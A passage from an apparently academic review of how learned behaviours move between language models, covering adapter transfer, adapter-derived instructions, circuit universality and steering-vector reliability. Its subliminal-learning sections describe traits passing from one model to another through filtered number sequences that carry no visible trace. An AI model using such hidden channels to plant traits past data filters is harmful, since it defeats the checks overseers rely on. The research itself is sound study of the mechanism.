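Wang and colleagues call the transfer lossless because the new adapter outperforms both the donor and the unadapted recipient. That is a low standard when the recipient is already better than the donor. On the Python problems, Gemma already scored 11 points higher than the donor, and the transfer added another 11. As with steering vectors, the training may only have made Gemma use an ability it already had, or taught it the expected format.

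A further comparison with an adapter trained on the recipient using the original data would show the native effect, and one with answers from the donor without its adapter would show how much the adapter contributed.

Wang and colleagues compared different training inputs on the reasoning tasks with Llama-2-13B. Accuracy was 37.3% with random Wikipedia text, 39.8% with the five examples alone, 42.0% with unfiltered questions and 43.4% with filtered ones. Most of the gain therefore came from relevant questions, and filtering them added a little more.

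### Personal adapters on a phone

In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) ran both of the missing comparisons. They consider a phone whose language model has an adapter trained on the owner's choices, such as how the owner tags films. When the manufacturer replaces the base model, the old adapter may not fit. For example, Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24, three quarters of which use a different kind of attention. The phone may still have the film descriptions but not the owner's tags.

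Heirloom runs the old model on these descriptions and saves its probability for each of 15 tags. It then unloads the old model and trains an adapter on the new one to match the probabilities:

minimise the average over films of KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

Training starts from the manufacturer's general film-tagging adapter, which is also the baseline. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for 19 users.

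| Model and adapter | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, personal adapter | 54.3 | 58.9 | 57.0 |
| New model, manufacturer's adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Distilled from a donor without the personal adapter | 43.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Heirloom, other people's films | 53.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Heirloom, owner's films | 56.2 | 59.5 | 56.7 |
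| Retrained with the owner's tags | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |

When the native effect is measured by retraining, retention with the owner's films is 0.97, 0.88 and 0.96 across the three upgrades. A donor without the personal adapter helped modestly in only one of them, so most of the gain depends on what the old adapter had learned.

However, the old adapter had been trained on the same films, and its predictions often reproduce the missing tags. That is useful for the phone's owner, but it makes the method close to ordinary retraining. The results with other people's films, where retention is 0.84, 0.78 and 0.85, are better evidence that the donor's answers convey general preferences.

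Heirloom also outperformed copying. In an update of Qwen3-4B that kept the same architecture, the manufacturer's adapter scored 44.5%, the copied adapter 51.6%, Heirloom 58.1% and retraining 58.3%. Starting Heirloom from the copied adapter instead of the manufacturer's lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points. Xu and colleagues had found that an old adapter was a useful starting point, but they compared it with training from scratch, whereas the manufacturer's adapter had already learned the general task.

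Chen, Ni and colleagues also tried a version of the Trans-LoRA filter on generated film descriptions. It changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Distillation copies the donor's mistakes along with its preferences. In the smallest upgrade, 14% of the old model's correct answers became wrong with Heirloom, compared with 21% after retraining on the owner's tags. But retraining corrected more of the old model's wrong answers.

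### Turning an adapter into written instructions

A recipient can also get the behaviour from instructions in its prompt, without any training. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to write such instructions, called skill documents, from adapters. This worked fairly well when the adapter had learned to recite a document. Most adapters learn only from examples of the behaviour, and from such adapters a trained writer model recovered 1–2% of the instructions.

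For adapters of this usual kind, the researchers gave a Claude agent access to the base model with and without the adapter. The agent ran both versions on the same tasks, looked for steps where they chose differently, and wrote a document of advice of up to about 800 words. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a shelf. Qwen2.5-7B won 25% of the 134 test games on its own, 81% with its adapter, and 58% on average with one of these documents.

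Models that couldn't load the adapter then received one document, chosen using separate development games. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate rose from 0.052 to 0.545, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.022 to 0.664.

The adapter may explain only part of these large gains. Both recipients had failed mostly by typing invalid commands, which any document about the game would help to correct. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 52% with documents written from an adapter for a different task, not reliably below the 58%. In another version, the agent revised its advice according to how many games it won. These documents raised Llama to 45% when the agent had the adapter and 41% when it didn't, so a capable agent could apparently work out much of the advice from the game itself.

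The adapter made more difference when nobody could have guessed its behaviour. One adapter converted commands for Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, into configuration files with arbitrary conventions. Documents written from this adapter led to exactly the right file in 21% of cases, compared with 0% for documents from the wrong adapter.

Even a correct document may not reproduce the behaviour. Swadha and colleagues trained two ALFWorld adapters to have pointless habits, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. The agent wrote down the correct habit in 10 of 12 sessions, but with the document, Qwen2.5-7B won while following the habit in only 0.5% of games for one habit and 5.3% for the other. The models with the adapters followed the habits in more than 80% of games.

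Documents also helped with different games than adapters did. With the original ALFWorld adapter, the model won every game about heating, cooling or cleaning an object but none that needed two objects. With documents from the revision process, the model won 35–43% of the two-object games but lost many of the other games.

### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, published by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They used a system prompt to make a model love owls, then had it generate number sequences. They filtered out anything related to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. The copy developed a preference for owls. Code and written reasoning could transmit traits too.

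*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) repeated the experiment with 30,000 number lists per animal, and Llama-3.1-8B named the target animal almost every time.

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer mostly failed between models with different starting weights. They also gave a theoretical reason why a shared start should help. A simplified version uses squared error and a donor that acquired its trait by fine-tuning. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + Δ the donor's weights. On any prompt x, the donor's output differs from the recipient's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) gives the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step that reduces this difference changes the recipient's weights by

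η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ

where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with Δ is η‖J(x)Δ‖², which is never negative. Training on any prompt, even one about numbers, therefore moves the recipient towards the donor or leaves it no further away in that direction.

For example, suppose the numbers a network outputs depend on the sum of two weights, and its score for owls depends only on the first. The donor's first weight is 1 higher than the recipient's. Gradient descent matches the donor's numbers by raising both of the recipient's weights by 0.5, which also raises its owl score by 0.5. In a separately trained network, the numbers might depend on two other weights, so matching the donor's numbers would leave the owl score unchanged.

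### Learning the donor's steering vector

In June 2026, Blank and colleagues proposed that the recipient learns a steering vector, and tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. The donor's vector is the mean difference between its activations under the trait's system prompt and under a neutral one. The recipient's vector is the average change in its activations caused by fine-tuning. These vectors became increasingly aligned during training, whereas the vectors of models trained on ordinary numbers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the donor's.

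Steering the original model with the recipient's vector produced the trait without fine-tuning. Resetting the fine-tuned model's activations along that vector to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait.

Blank and colleagues also intervened on the donor, removing its vector while it wrote the numbers but keeping the system prompt. This prevented nearly all of the transfer. When they replaced the system prompt with the vector, the donor's numbers transmitted the trait. These experiments are strong evidence that the vector accounts for much of the effect, though they acknowledge that it doesn't account for all of it.

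The account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, those that responded better to steering generally transferred better. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and none of those four transferred.

On this account, a steering vector for cats affects text about cats in ways related to the concept's meaning, but it also has accidental effects on unrelated text, such as number lists. Filtering the data leaves only the accidental effects, which differ from model to model. Translated steering vectors show that separately trained models can represent a concept along related directions, so the use of number lists would be what prevents transfer between such models here.

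To test this, Blank and colleagues steered OLMo-3-7B with its own vectors while it predicted numbers that Qwen had written under the same traits. Steering made these predictions worse, whereas a model's own vectors generally improved its predictions of numbers it had written itself. The result fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the test measured prediction and did not train a recipient on another model's numbers.

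### Accidental links between animals and numbers

In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe offered an account of how a model's love of an animal affects the numbers it writes. A model that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, or the connection might be an accident of the weights. To distinguish these possibilities, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both donor and recipient. Noise should weaken meaningful associations but create more accidental ones, which the donor and recipient would share.

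Transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma-2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, which supports the explanation based on accidental connections. An important control would be to add different noise to the donor and the recipient, which should remove the increase if shared accidental connections explain it.

So far this agrees with Blank and colleagues, who also attribute the signal in the numbers to model-specific effects. The disagreement is about what the recipient learns. When Hadley and Gultepe gave the donor its trait with a steering vector, the recipient's activations shifted along that vector, most strongly at the same layer. When they used a system prompt, they found no such match. They also trained a single steering vector on the numbers instead of an adapter. The trained vector transferred the trait better than an adapter when the donor was steered, but did not transfer it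 reliably when the donor was prompted.

Part of the conflict may come from differences in measurement. Hadley and Gultepe compared the recipient with a vector from requests like "Tell me about" a given animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the system prompt. A recipient could learn that shift without matching the vector from the requests. The failed attempt to train a vector is harder to reconcile, although the two groups mostly used different models. A direct test would be to calculate Blank and colleagues' vector in Hadley and Gultepe's recipients and steer with it.

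*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides evidence against a stronger claim in the August account, that donors map traits to numbers almost at random, so that even similar animals might produce quite different numbers. Zhao and Zhong measured how training on data for one trait changed a model's preferences for 30 related ones, always using the same model as donor and recipient. Transfer was concentrated among similar traits. In 75% of cases, another trait gained more than the donor's own. For example, data from a donor that preferred emerald raised the probability of green more than that of emerald.

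Transfer also tended to be stronger when the changes in output probabilities were more similar, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72 across twelve settings. Steering with the donor's prompt vector predicted transfer somewhat better, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81. This supports the June account but is also compatible with accidental links. If the vectors for emerald and green point in similar directions, their accidental effects on numbers should be similar too.

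### Whether a shared starting model is necessary

Two models usually differ in starting weights, training data and architecture at once. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these factors using small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They fine-tuned donors to prefer an animal, trained recipients on numbers the donors generated, and trained controls on numbers from unbiased models. The table counts a run as positive if the recipient gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

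| Donor and recipient | Positive runs | Median increase in positive runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
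| OLMo, different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every condition had far more positive runs than expected by chance, so none of the shared properties is necessary. But transfer was much weaker between different models. Sharing the final trained weights helps most. Starting weights don't seem especially important by themselves, since changing only the order of Pythia's training data reduced the median increase from 35.3 to 6.0 points.

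This contradicts the strict claim that subliminal learning requires a shared starting point, but not the original finding that it mostly needs one. Cloud and colleagues used larger chat models. Tang and colleagues measured the probability of the next token, which can reveal changes too small to alter many answers, and searched thousands of runs for any effect. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the recipient worse at predicting text. An increase of one or two points could easily have looked like a failure in the earlier experiments.

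The signal may also be simpler in small models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the donor used each number. This kept 40–92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling numbers across responses removed most of the effect.

In a second set of experiments, the recipient learned from the donor's probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary text. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, these probabilities include the probability of "bear", even when the text never mentions bears. In a related experiment that left animal names out of the training objective, transfer fell sharply, and almost nothing transferred from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. The bear transfer therefore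 looks more like ordinary distillation and is weak evidence against Cloud and colleagues' result.

Blank and colleagues found that transfer needed an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and that it didn't occur when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, including when they trained all the weights, so an adaptive optimiser and training only some of the weights can't be general requirements.

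In the pretraining study, Tang and colleagues paired donors and recipients from different stages of Pythia's training and found that some stages worked better as donors than as recipients. The product of one number for the donor and one for the recipient, corrected for how close the stages were, explained 95–98% of the variation in transfer. A failed transfer between two models is therefore weak evidence that their internals don't match, unless the same donor succeeds with other recipients and the same recipient learns from other donors.

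## Looking for the same circuit in separately trained models

Researchers can also compare two networks without transferring anything, by finding the circuit each one uses for the same task and checking whether the circuits match. Most of the evidence about circuits in separately trained models comes from such comparisons. They can show that the recipient already has an equivalent of the donor's circuit, but not that the donor's own circuit would work in the recipient.

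Circuits can match at three levels. Two circuits use the same algorithm if they compute the same intermediate results in the same order. They have the same kinds of component if similar parts, such as attention heads that attend to the previous token, carry out each step. They have the same individual units if each neuron or head in one has a counterpart in the other that responds to the same inputs, even if the counterpart is at a different position in its layer.

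Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats doing the same job as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. He says circuits can also match in when they form during training, which layers they occupy, how their parts connect and how they are arranged geometrically.

### The universality claim and induction heads

Universality is the idea that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. In 2015, Li and colleagues compared individual neurons across networks with the same architecture but different random initial weights. Olah and colleagues made universality a general hypothesis in 2020, pointing to similar early layers in vision models. They argued that what kind of research makes sense depends on how far the hypothesis holds. If its strongest form were true, researchers could compile something like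 a periodic table of recurring features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study a few important models one at a time.

The clearest recurring component in language models is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story introduces "Mina Harrow" and later mentions "Mina". In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the activation at "Harrow" records that "Mina" came before it. At the second "Mina", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Harrow", the token that followed the first "Mina", and raises its score as the next token.

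Trott considers induction heads a particularly good candidate for a general mechanism. They appear in models of various sizes, form at similar points in training and tend to occupy similar relative depths. They also help with the training task, since repeated sequences are common in text. Because they are a favourable case, their recurrence is weak evidence about whether models share a circuit for something like politeness. Researchers disagree about how much induction heads contribute to learning from examples in a prompt.

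Trott tested how consistently previous-token heads develop across training runs, using nine runs for each of four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. At 16 checkpoints, he measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token and tracked the highest value in each model. In all four sizes, this value began to rise sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between two models' curves was 0.99 for the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. However, any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will be strongly correlated, so these figures overstate how closely the timing matches.

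The heads' locations varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Trott looked only at attention patterns, so he can't say whether later layers used the information in the same way.

### Different algorithms with the same accuracy

In 2023, researchers tested universality in networks small enough for them to work out the whole algorithm. One task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda and colleagues had found that a one-layer transformer solved it with what later researchers called the Clock algorithm. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises the steps. The network represents each number as a rotation, combines the two rotations with a trigonometric identity, and then rotates backwards by each possible answer to calculate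 that answer's score. With α and β for the angles of the two numbers and γ for the angle of a possible answer:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

score = cos(α + β − γ)

The score is highest when the answer's angle equals the total.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that some networks use a different algorithm, called Pizza. It also starts with numbers on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The table shows four pairs that add up to 2 on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees.

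| Pair | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30°, 30° | 60° | 30° | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 240°, 180° | 60° | 210° | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 270°, 150° | 60° | 210° | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 300°, 120° | 60° | none | 0.00 |

The directions 30° and 210° are opposite ends of the same line, and doubling either gives 60°, the angle for 2. For 10 and 4, the midpoint is at the centre, so this circle gives no answer. A network can solve this problem by using several circles with different spacings, because two numbers opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that networks often ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel.

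Clock and Pizza networks can have the same accuracy, and a probe would find numbers arranged in a circle in both. A researcher could tell them apart by checking whether the correct answer's score depends on how far apart the two input numbers are. With a single circle, the score depends on that distance in Pizza but not in Clock. The difference also matters for transfer, because rotating Clock's total by 30 degrees raises the answer by 1, while rotating Pizza's midpoint by 30 degrees raises it by 2.

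Zhong and colleagues also found that networks switched sharply between the algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed. Two networks with similar architectures and the same training task can therefore learn different mechanisms.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a broader set of tasks in which networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be the rotations and reflections of a square, and the network has to find the single movement that has the same effect as two in a row. The networks consistently learned an algorithm based on representing each element as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices combines their elements. The rotations in modular addition are a simple case of this algorithm.

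A group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, just as modular addition has several possible circles. Chughtai and colleagues could describe the whole family of circuits that networks learned, but each network learned an arbitrary selection of them in an arbitrary order. They called this mixed evidence for universality. A researcher who knew the algorithm would know what to look for in the next network, but not exactly which version they would find.

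### Neurons that recur across training runs

Comparing individual neurons is a much stricter test. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1–5% of neurons were universal across transformers trained from different random starts, according to *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024).

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed up with five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training. They recorded each neuron's activity over 5 million tokens, then searched another copy for the neuron whose activity correlated best with it. Searching thousands of neurons will often turn up a fairly good match by chance, so they subtracted the best match from a randomly mixed version of the same layer:

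excess = best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a mixed one

The mixed layer is built from the same activations, but its individual entries no longer correspond to neurons. If the best real match is 0.80 and the best mixed match is 0.25, the excess is 0.55. Nandan and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5.

By this standard, 4.74% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.71% after 300,000. This share depends heavily on the cutoff. At the end of training, 11.33% of neurons passed with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.41% with 0.6. These percentages are averages over pairs of models, so fewer neurons may have partners in all five. More than 80% of the universal neurons remained universal at the next checkpoint.

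Nandan and colleagues also report that switching off the universal neurons changed the model's predictions considerably, while switching off all the others barely changed them. This is hard to believe, because the others make up about 94% of the MLP neurons. Universal neurons in the first layer had an especially large effect, so the comparison may partly reflect which layers the two groups came from. A better control would be to switch off random sets of neurons that match the universal set in number at each layer.

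Models with few matching neurons may still have learned the same things, because each could spread the same information over different combinations of neurons.

### The same algorithm with changing heads

Circuits can keep the same algorithm while their individual heads change, even within one training run. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training. For each of four simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when they replaced activations outside it with those from an altered prompt.

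Their most detailed analysis was of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small. In Pythia, the circuit worked in three steps. First, induction heads provided information about the repeated name, as did heads that detect duplicate tokens in the larger models. Then other heads used this information to direct attention away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copied "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lowered the score of "John".

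For each step, Tigges and colleagues disabled the expected heads and compared the effect with that of disabling all the heads that could have contributed. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the effect, and for more than 70% at the final step. These figures stayed fairly stable through training and were high across models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But with a score of 50%, much of the effect could still come from other heads that work differently.

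The individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one after 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that role to another head six layers deeper. The model's performance barely changed. So although a later checkpoint inherits its coordinates from an earlier one, a head in the same position may not still do the same job.

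The same kind of component can affect the task differently in different models. In GPT-2, copy-suppression heads hurt performance by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia these heads helped by lowering the score of the wrong name.

Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components. A small model's circuit may therefore be a useful but incomplete outline of a larger model's. The models all came from one family and were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

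### Transformers and Mamba

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model that shared its tokenizer and training data. Mamba has no attention heads. It keeps a running memory, called a state, and updates it at each token. Before each update, a short convolution mixes in information from the last few tokens.

Since Mamba has no counterpart to an MLP neuron, Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Mamba and Pythia into features. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature that correlated best with it over a million tokens. The average correlation was 0.74. It was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts, and only 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore seems to come from the autoencoders, and little from the difference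 in architecture. Comparing individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

More than 30% of Pythia's features matched a feature in the other model with a correlation above 0.95, but the best-matched features were mostly simple ones that respond to single tokens. Two models with the same tokenizer get this information directly from their input, so these matches are weak evidence of what the models learned. Most matches between more complex features scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Training autoencoders on untrained models would show how much of the agreement comes from the input alone.

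The comparison of induction circuits is more informative. Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen connections. In Mamba, the most important information passed through the state in layer 17 of 24. In the example with "Mina Harrow", the convolution merges the two words and the state stores the pair. At the second "Mina", the model retrieves "Harrow" from the state.

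This is the same algorithm as in a transformer, because both models link each token to the one before it and later look up what followed. Mamba uses a convolution and a state in place of two attention heads. Mamba also stores the pair one token late, when it reads the word after "Harrow", and Wang and colleagues don't know why. They compared the circuits qualitatively and did not measure how similar they were.

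### Separating the task, the language and the model

Wang and colleagues also found that matching features usually sat at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 tended to match one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) got a very different result for two separately trained coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. He measured how the models process 58 constructs in Python, such as loops and imports, and 57 in Rust. Using two languages and two models let him separate differences between languages from differences between models.

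For each construct, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that only mentioned its keyword, for instance in a comment. At each layer, he counted an MLP output unit as active if its value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, and kept the units that were active throughout a set of prompts. His main measure is the share of a construct's units that were not also active for the keyword alone. He did not trace connections between the units in these "circuits", so they are much more loosely defined than the induction circuit.

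| Measure | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 28 | 32 |
| Layer with the highest share, Python | about 19 | 6–7 |
| Layer with the highest share, Rust | about 17 | 6–7 |
| Average share, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Average share, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
| Overlap between equivalent Python and Rust constructs | 0.199 | 0.387 |

The constructs ranked similarly in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The models differed in where the construct-specific units were most concentrated and in how the number of active units grew across layers. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get their own circuits, while the model determines where those circuits are located and how they develop.

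The agreement may partly come from the prompts. Wilam thinks the share depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the language that any competent model would pick up. The difference in layers should also be interpreted cautiously, because models can use very different activation scales. A cutoff of 0.5 may be stricter in one model than in another, or in some layers than in others. Setting the cutoff relative to the typical activation in each layer would test whether scale explains the difference.

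Wilam also switched off construct-specific units, but only in Qwen and only on Python. For four constructs, this clearly lowered the probability of the correct token more in real uses of the keyword than in mentions of it, and the gap was wider than switching off random units produced. Two more constructs gave marginal results, and "break" failed the test. Qwen's peak is about two thirds of the way through the model, and DeepSeek's is about one fifth. If this difference is real, a researcher who matches layers by relative depth could put a steering vector in the wrong layer.

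*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports "transfer coefficients" between GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models. The name is misleading, because the coefficients measure overlap between circuits and no circuits were moved. Each coefficient is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The values ranged from 0.38 to 0.82 and were highest between two sizes of Llama. These figures are weak evidence, because the method leaves out attention heads, there is no comparison with random circuits, and the paper's conclusion gives the range as 52–82%, which conflicts with its own table.

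### When one network has many circuits

These comparisons are easiest to interpret if each network has just one circuit for a task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

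Eighty-five different circuits in the network each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with its activations. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They changed those neurons and checked whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm. With just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm. An explanation can therefore pass this test without being the only one that does.

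The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the decrease was no longer statistically significant beyond four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

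When a network's behaviour has many valid explanations, both similarities and differences between networks are harder to interpret. If a researcher looks for a familiar algorithm in two networks, both may contain it among many other valid explanations. If an automated search returns different circuits, the networks may still have similar sets of valid circuits, from which the search picked different ones. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search within one network, with different examples or random choices, and measuring how much the results vary. Wang and colleagues trained two sets of autoencoders on one Pythia model, which provides this kind of baseline for features, but the circuit comparisons need one too.

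Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatic one is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts and controls the model's behaviour, but this doesn't support the claim that two networks share a mechanism. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit. In their experiments, this still left more than one explanation, and they see little reason to reject a circuit just because it has one more neuron than another.

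Stricter tests may help more. Researchers could require an explanation to account for the whole network's internal states, and leave out a component only after showing that it has no effect. They could also combine several kinds of evidence. A circuit that forms at the expected time, fails in the expected way and responds correctly to interventions is more credible than one that only reproduces the network's answers.

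The problem may be less severe in language models, which have to do many tasks with the same weights and differ greatly from these small networks. Méloux and colleagues agree this is possible but argue that someone would have to demonstrate it. They also note that scientists sometimes have to accept rival descriptions that make the same predictions, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics.

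### What moving a whole circuit would require

None of these comparisons moved a circuit from one network into another. Sun and colleagues copied the weights of heads and neurons, but only between related models, where the coordinates already matched. Between separately trained models, each component of the circuit would need an interface with the recipient. If f is the computation done by one of the donor's components and k is the recipient's activation, the researcher would replace k with

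k + M f(Nk + c)

Here N and c convert the recipient's activation to the donor's coordinates, and M converts the component's output back, as with steering vectors.

For the induction circuit, N must let the previous-token head detect "Mina", and M's output must raise the recipient's score for "Harrow". The tokenizers also need to be similar. If the recipient splits "Harrow" into three tokens, the circuit has to continue the name one token at a time.

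The link between the two heads has different requirements. Suppose the previous-token head writes a vector u at "Harrow". The recipient's residual stream then contains Mu, and the induction head reads NMu. The link works if NMu is close to u, even if the recipient's own circuit never uses the direction Mu. But the recipient's layers between the two heads may overwrite the signal or respond to it in unexpected ways.

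Small losses in the link could have a large effect because attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If the correct position has a score of 10 and 999 others have a score of 0, it gets 96% of the attention. If the conversions reduce its score to 8, its share falls to 75%.

The recipient will probably have its own induction heads, so the researcher would have to disable them before inserting the donor's. Otherwise the recipient's performance would have little room to improve. Other heads might compensate for the disabled ones, so the right baseline is the recipient's performance with its induction heads disabled and none inserted. Controls could include unrelated heads from the donor and maps fitted on shuffled pairs of activations.

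Even if this restored the recipient's ability to continue repeated patterns, it wouldn't show that the recipient's original circuit worked in the same way, because the donor's heads would be supplying the mechanism. A better test would be to replace only the previous-token head and keep the recipient's own induction head. If the recipient still completed "Mina" with "Harrow", its induction head would have to be able to use the donor's signal after a linear conversion. That would be direct evidence that the two circuits pass information between their parts in a similar form.

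## Moving steering vectors between prompts, tasks and languages in one model

A steering vector can lose its effect even in the model it came from. For example, a researcher might compute a vector for flattery from one set of prompts and find that it does little after the system prompt changes. Fine-tuning may have altered the later layers in the case of the backtracking vector, but here the weights and coordinates are the same, so the new input must explain the loss.

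Computing a native vector in the new context helps to show why the old vector fails there. If the native vector works, the useful direction has changed. If it fails too, the problem is more likely to be in the readout, whose response depends on the current activation. The old vector may also have been unreliable from the start, failing on many of the original prompts despite a good average.

### Questions that move the wrong way

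In 2024, Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that hidden failures of this kind were common. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as wanting more power or being interested in music. They tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, which are now several generations old.

Their measure starts from the margin between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

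m(λ) = logit(answer with the trait) − logit(other answer)

They steered with seven multipliers λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the margins. Steerability is the slope of that line. If the margin is −3 at λ = −1, 0 without steering and 3 at λ = 1, steerability is 3. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

Steerability varied widely within every set, and in several sets it was negative for almost half of the questions. An average hides this, because a slope of 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half averages to 1, which looks like a modest success.

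The answer format caused part of the variation between questions, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B. In many sets, the vector had more effect when the answer with the trait was a particular letter, or when it was "Yes" rather than "No", and the favoured letter differed between sets. Balancing can remove a constant preference for one letter from the vector, but the later layers may still be easier to steer towards one letter than the other. These format effects explained much of the variation in some sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

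Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That seems a little strong, since the correlation leaves about 40% of the variation in rank unexplained. Datasets also differ in the quality of their questions, as well as in the trait they ask about. Ambiguous questions would steer badly in any model, and we would learn little from this about how models represent the trait.

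### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two measurements of activations that predicted how reliably a vector would steer Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 question sets of the same kind. Researchers can calculate both before steering the model.

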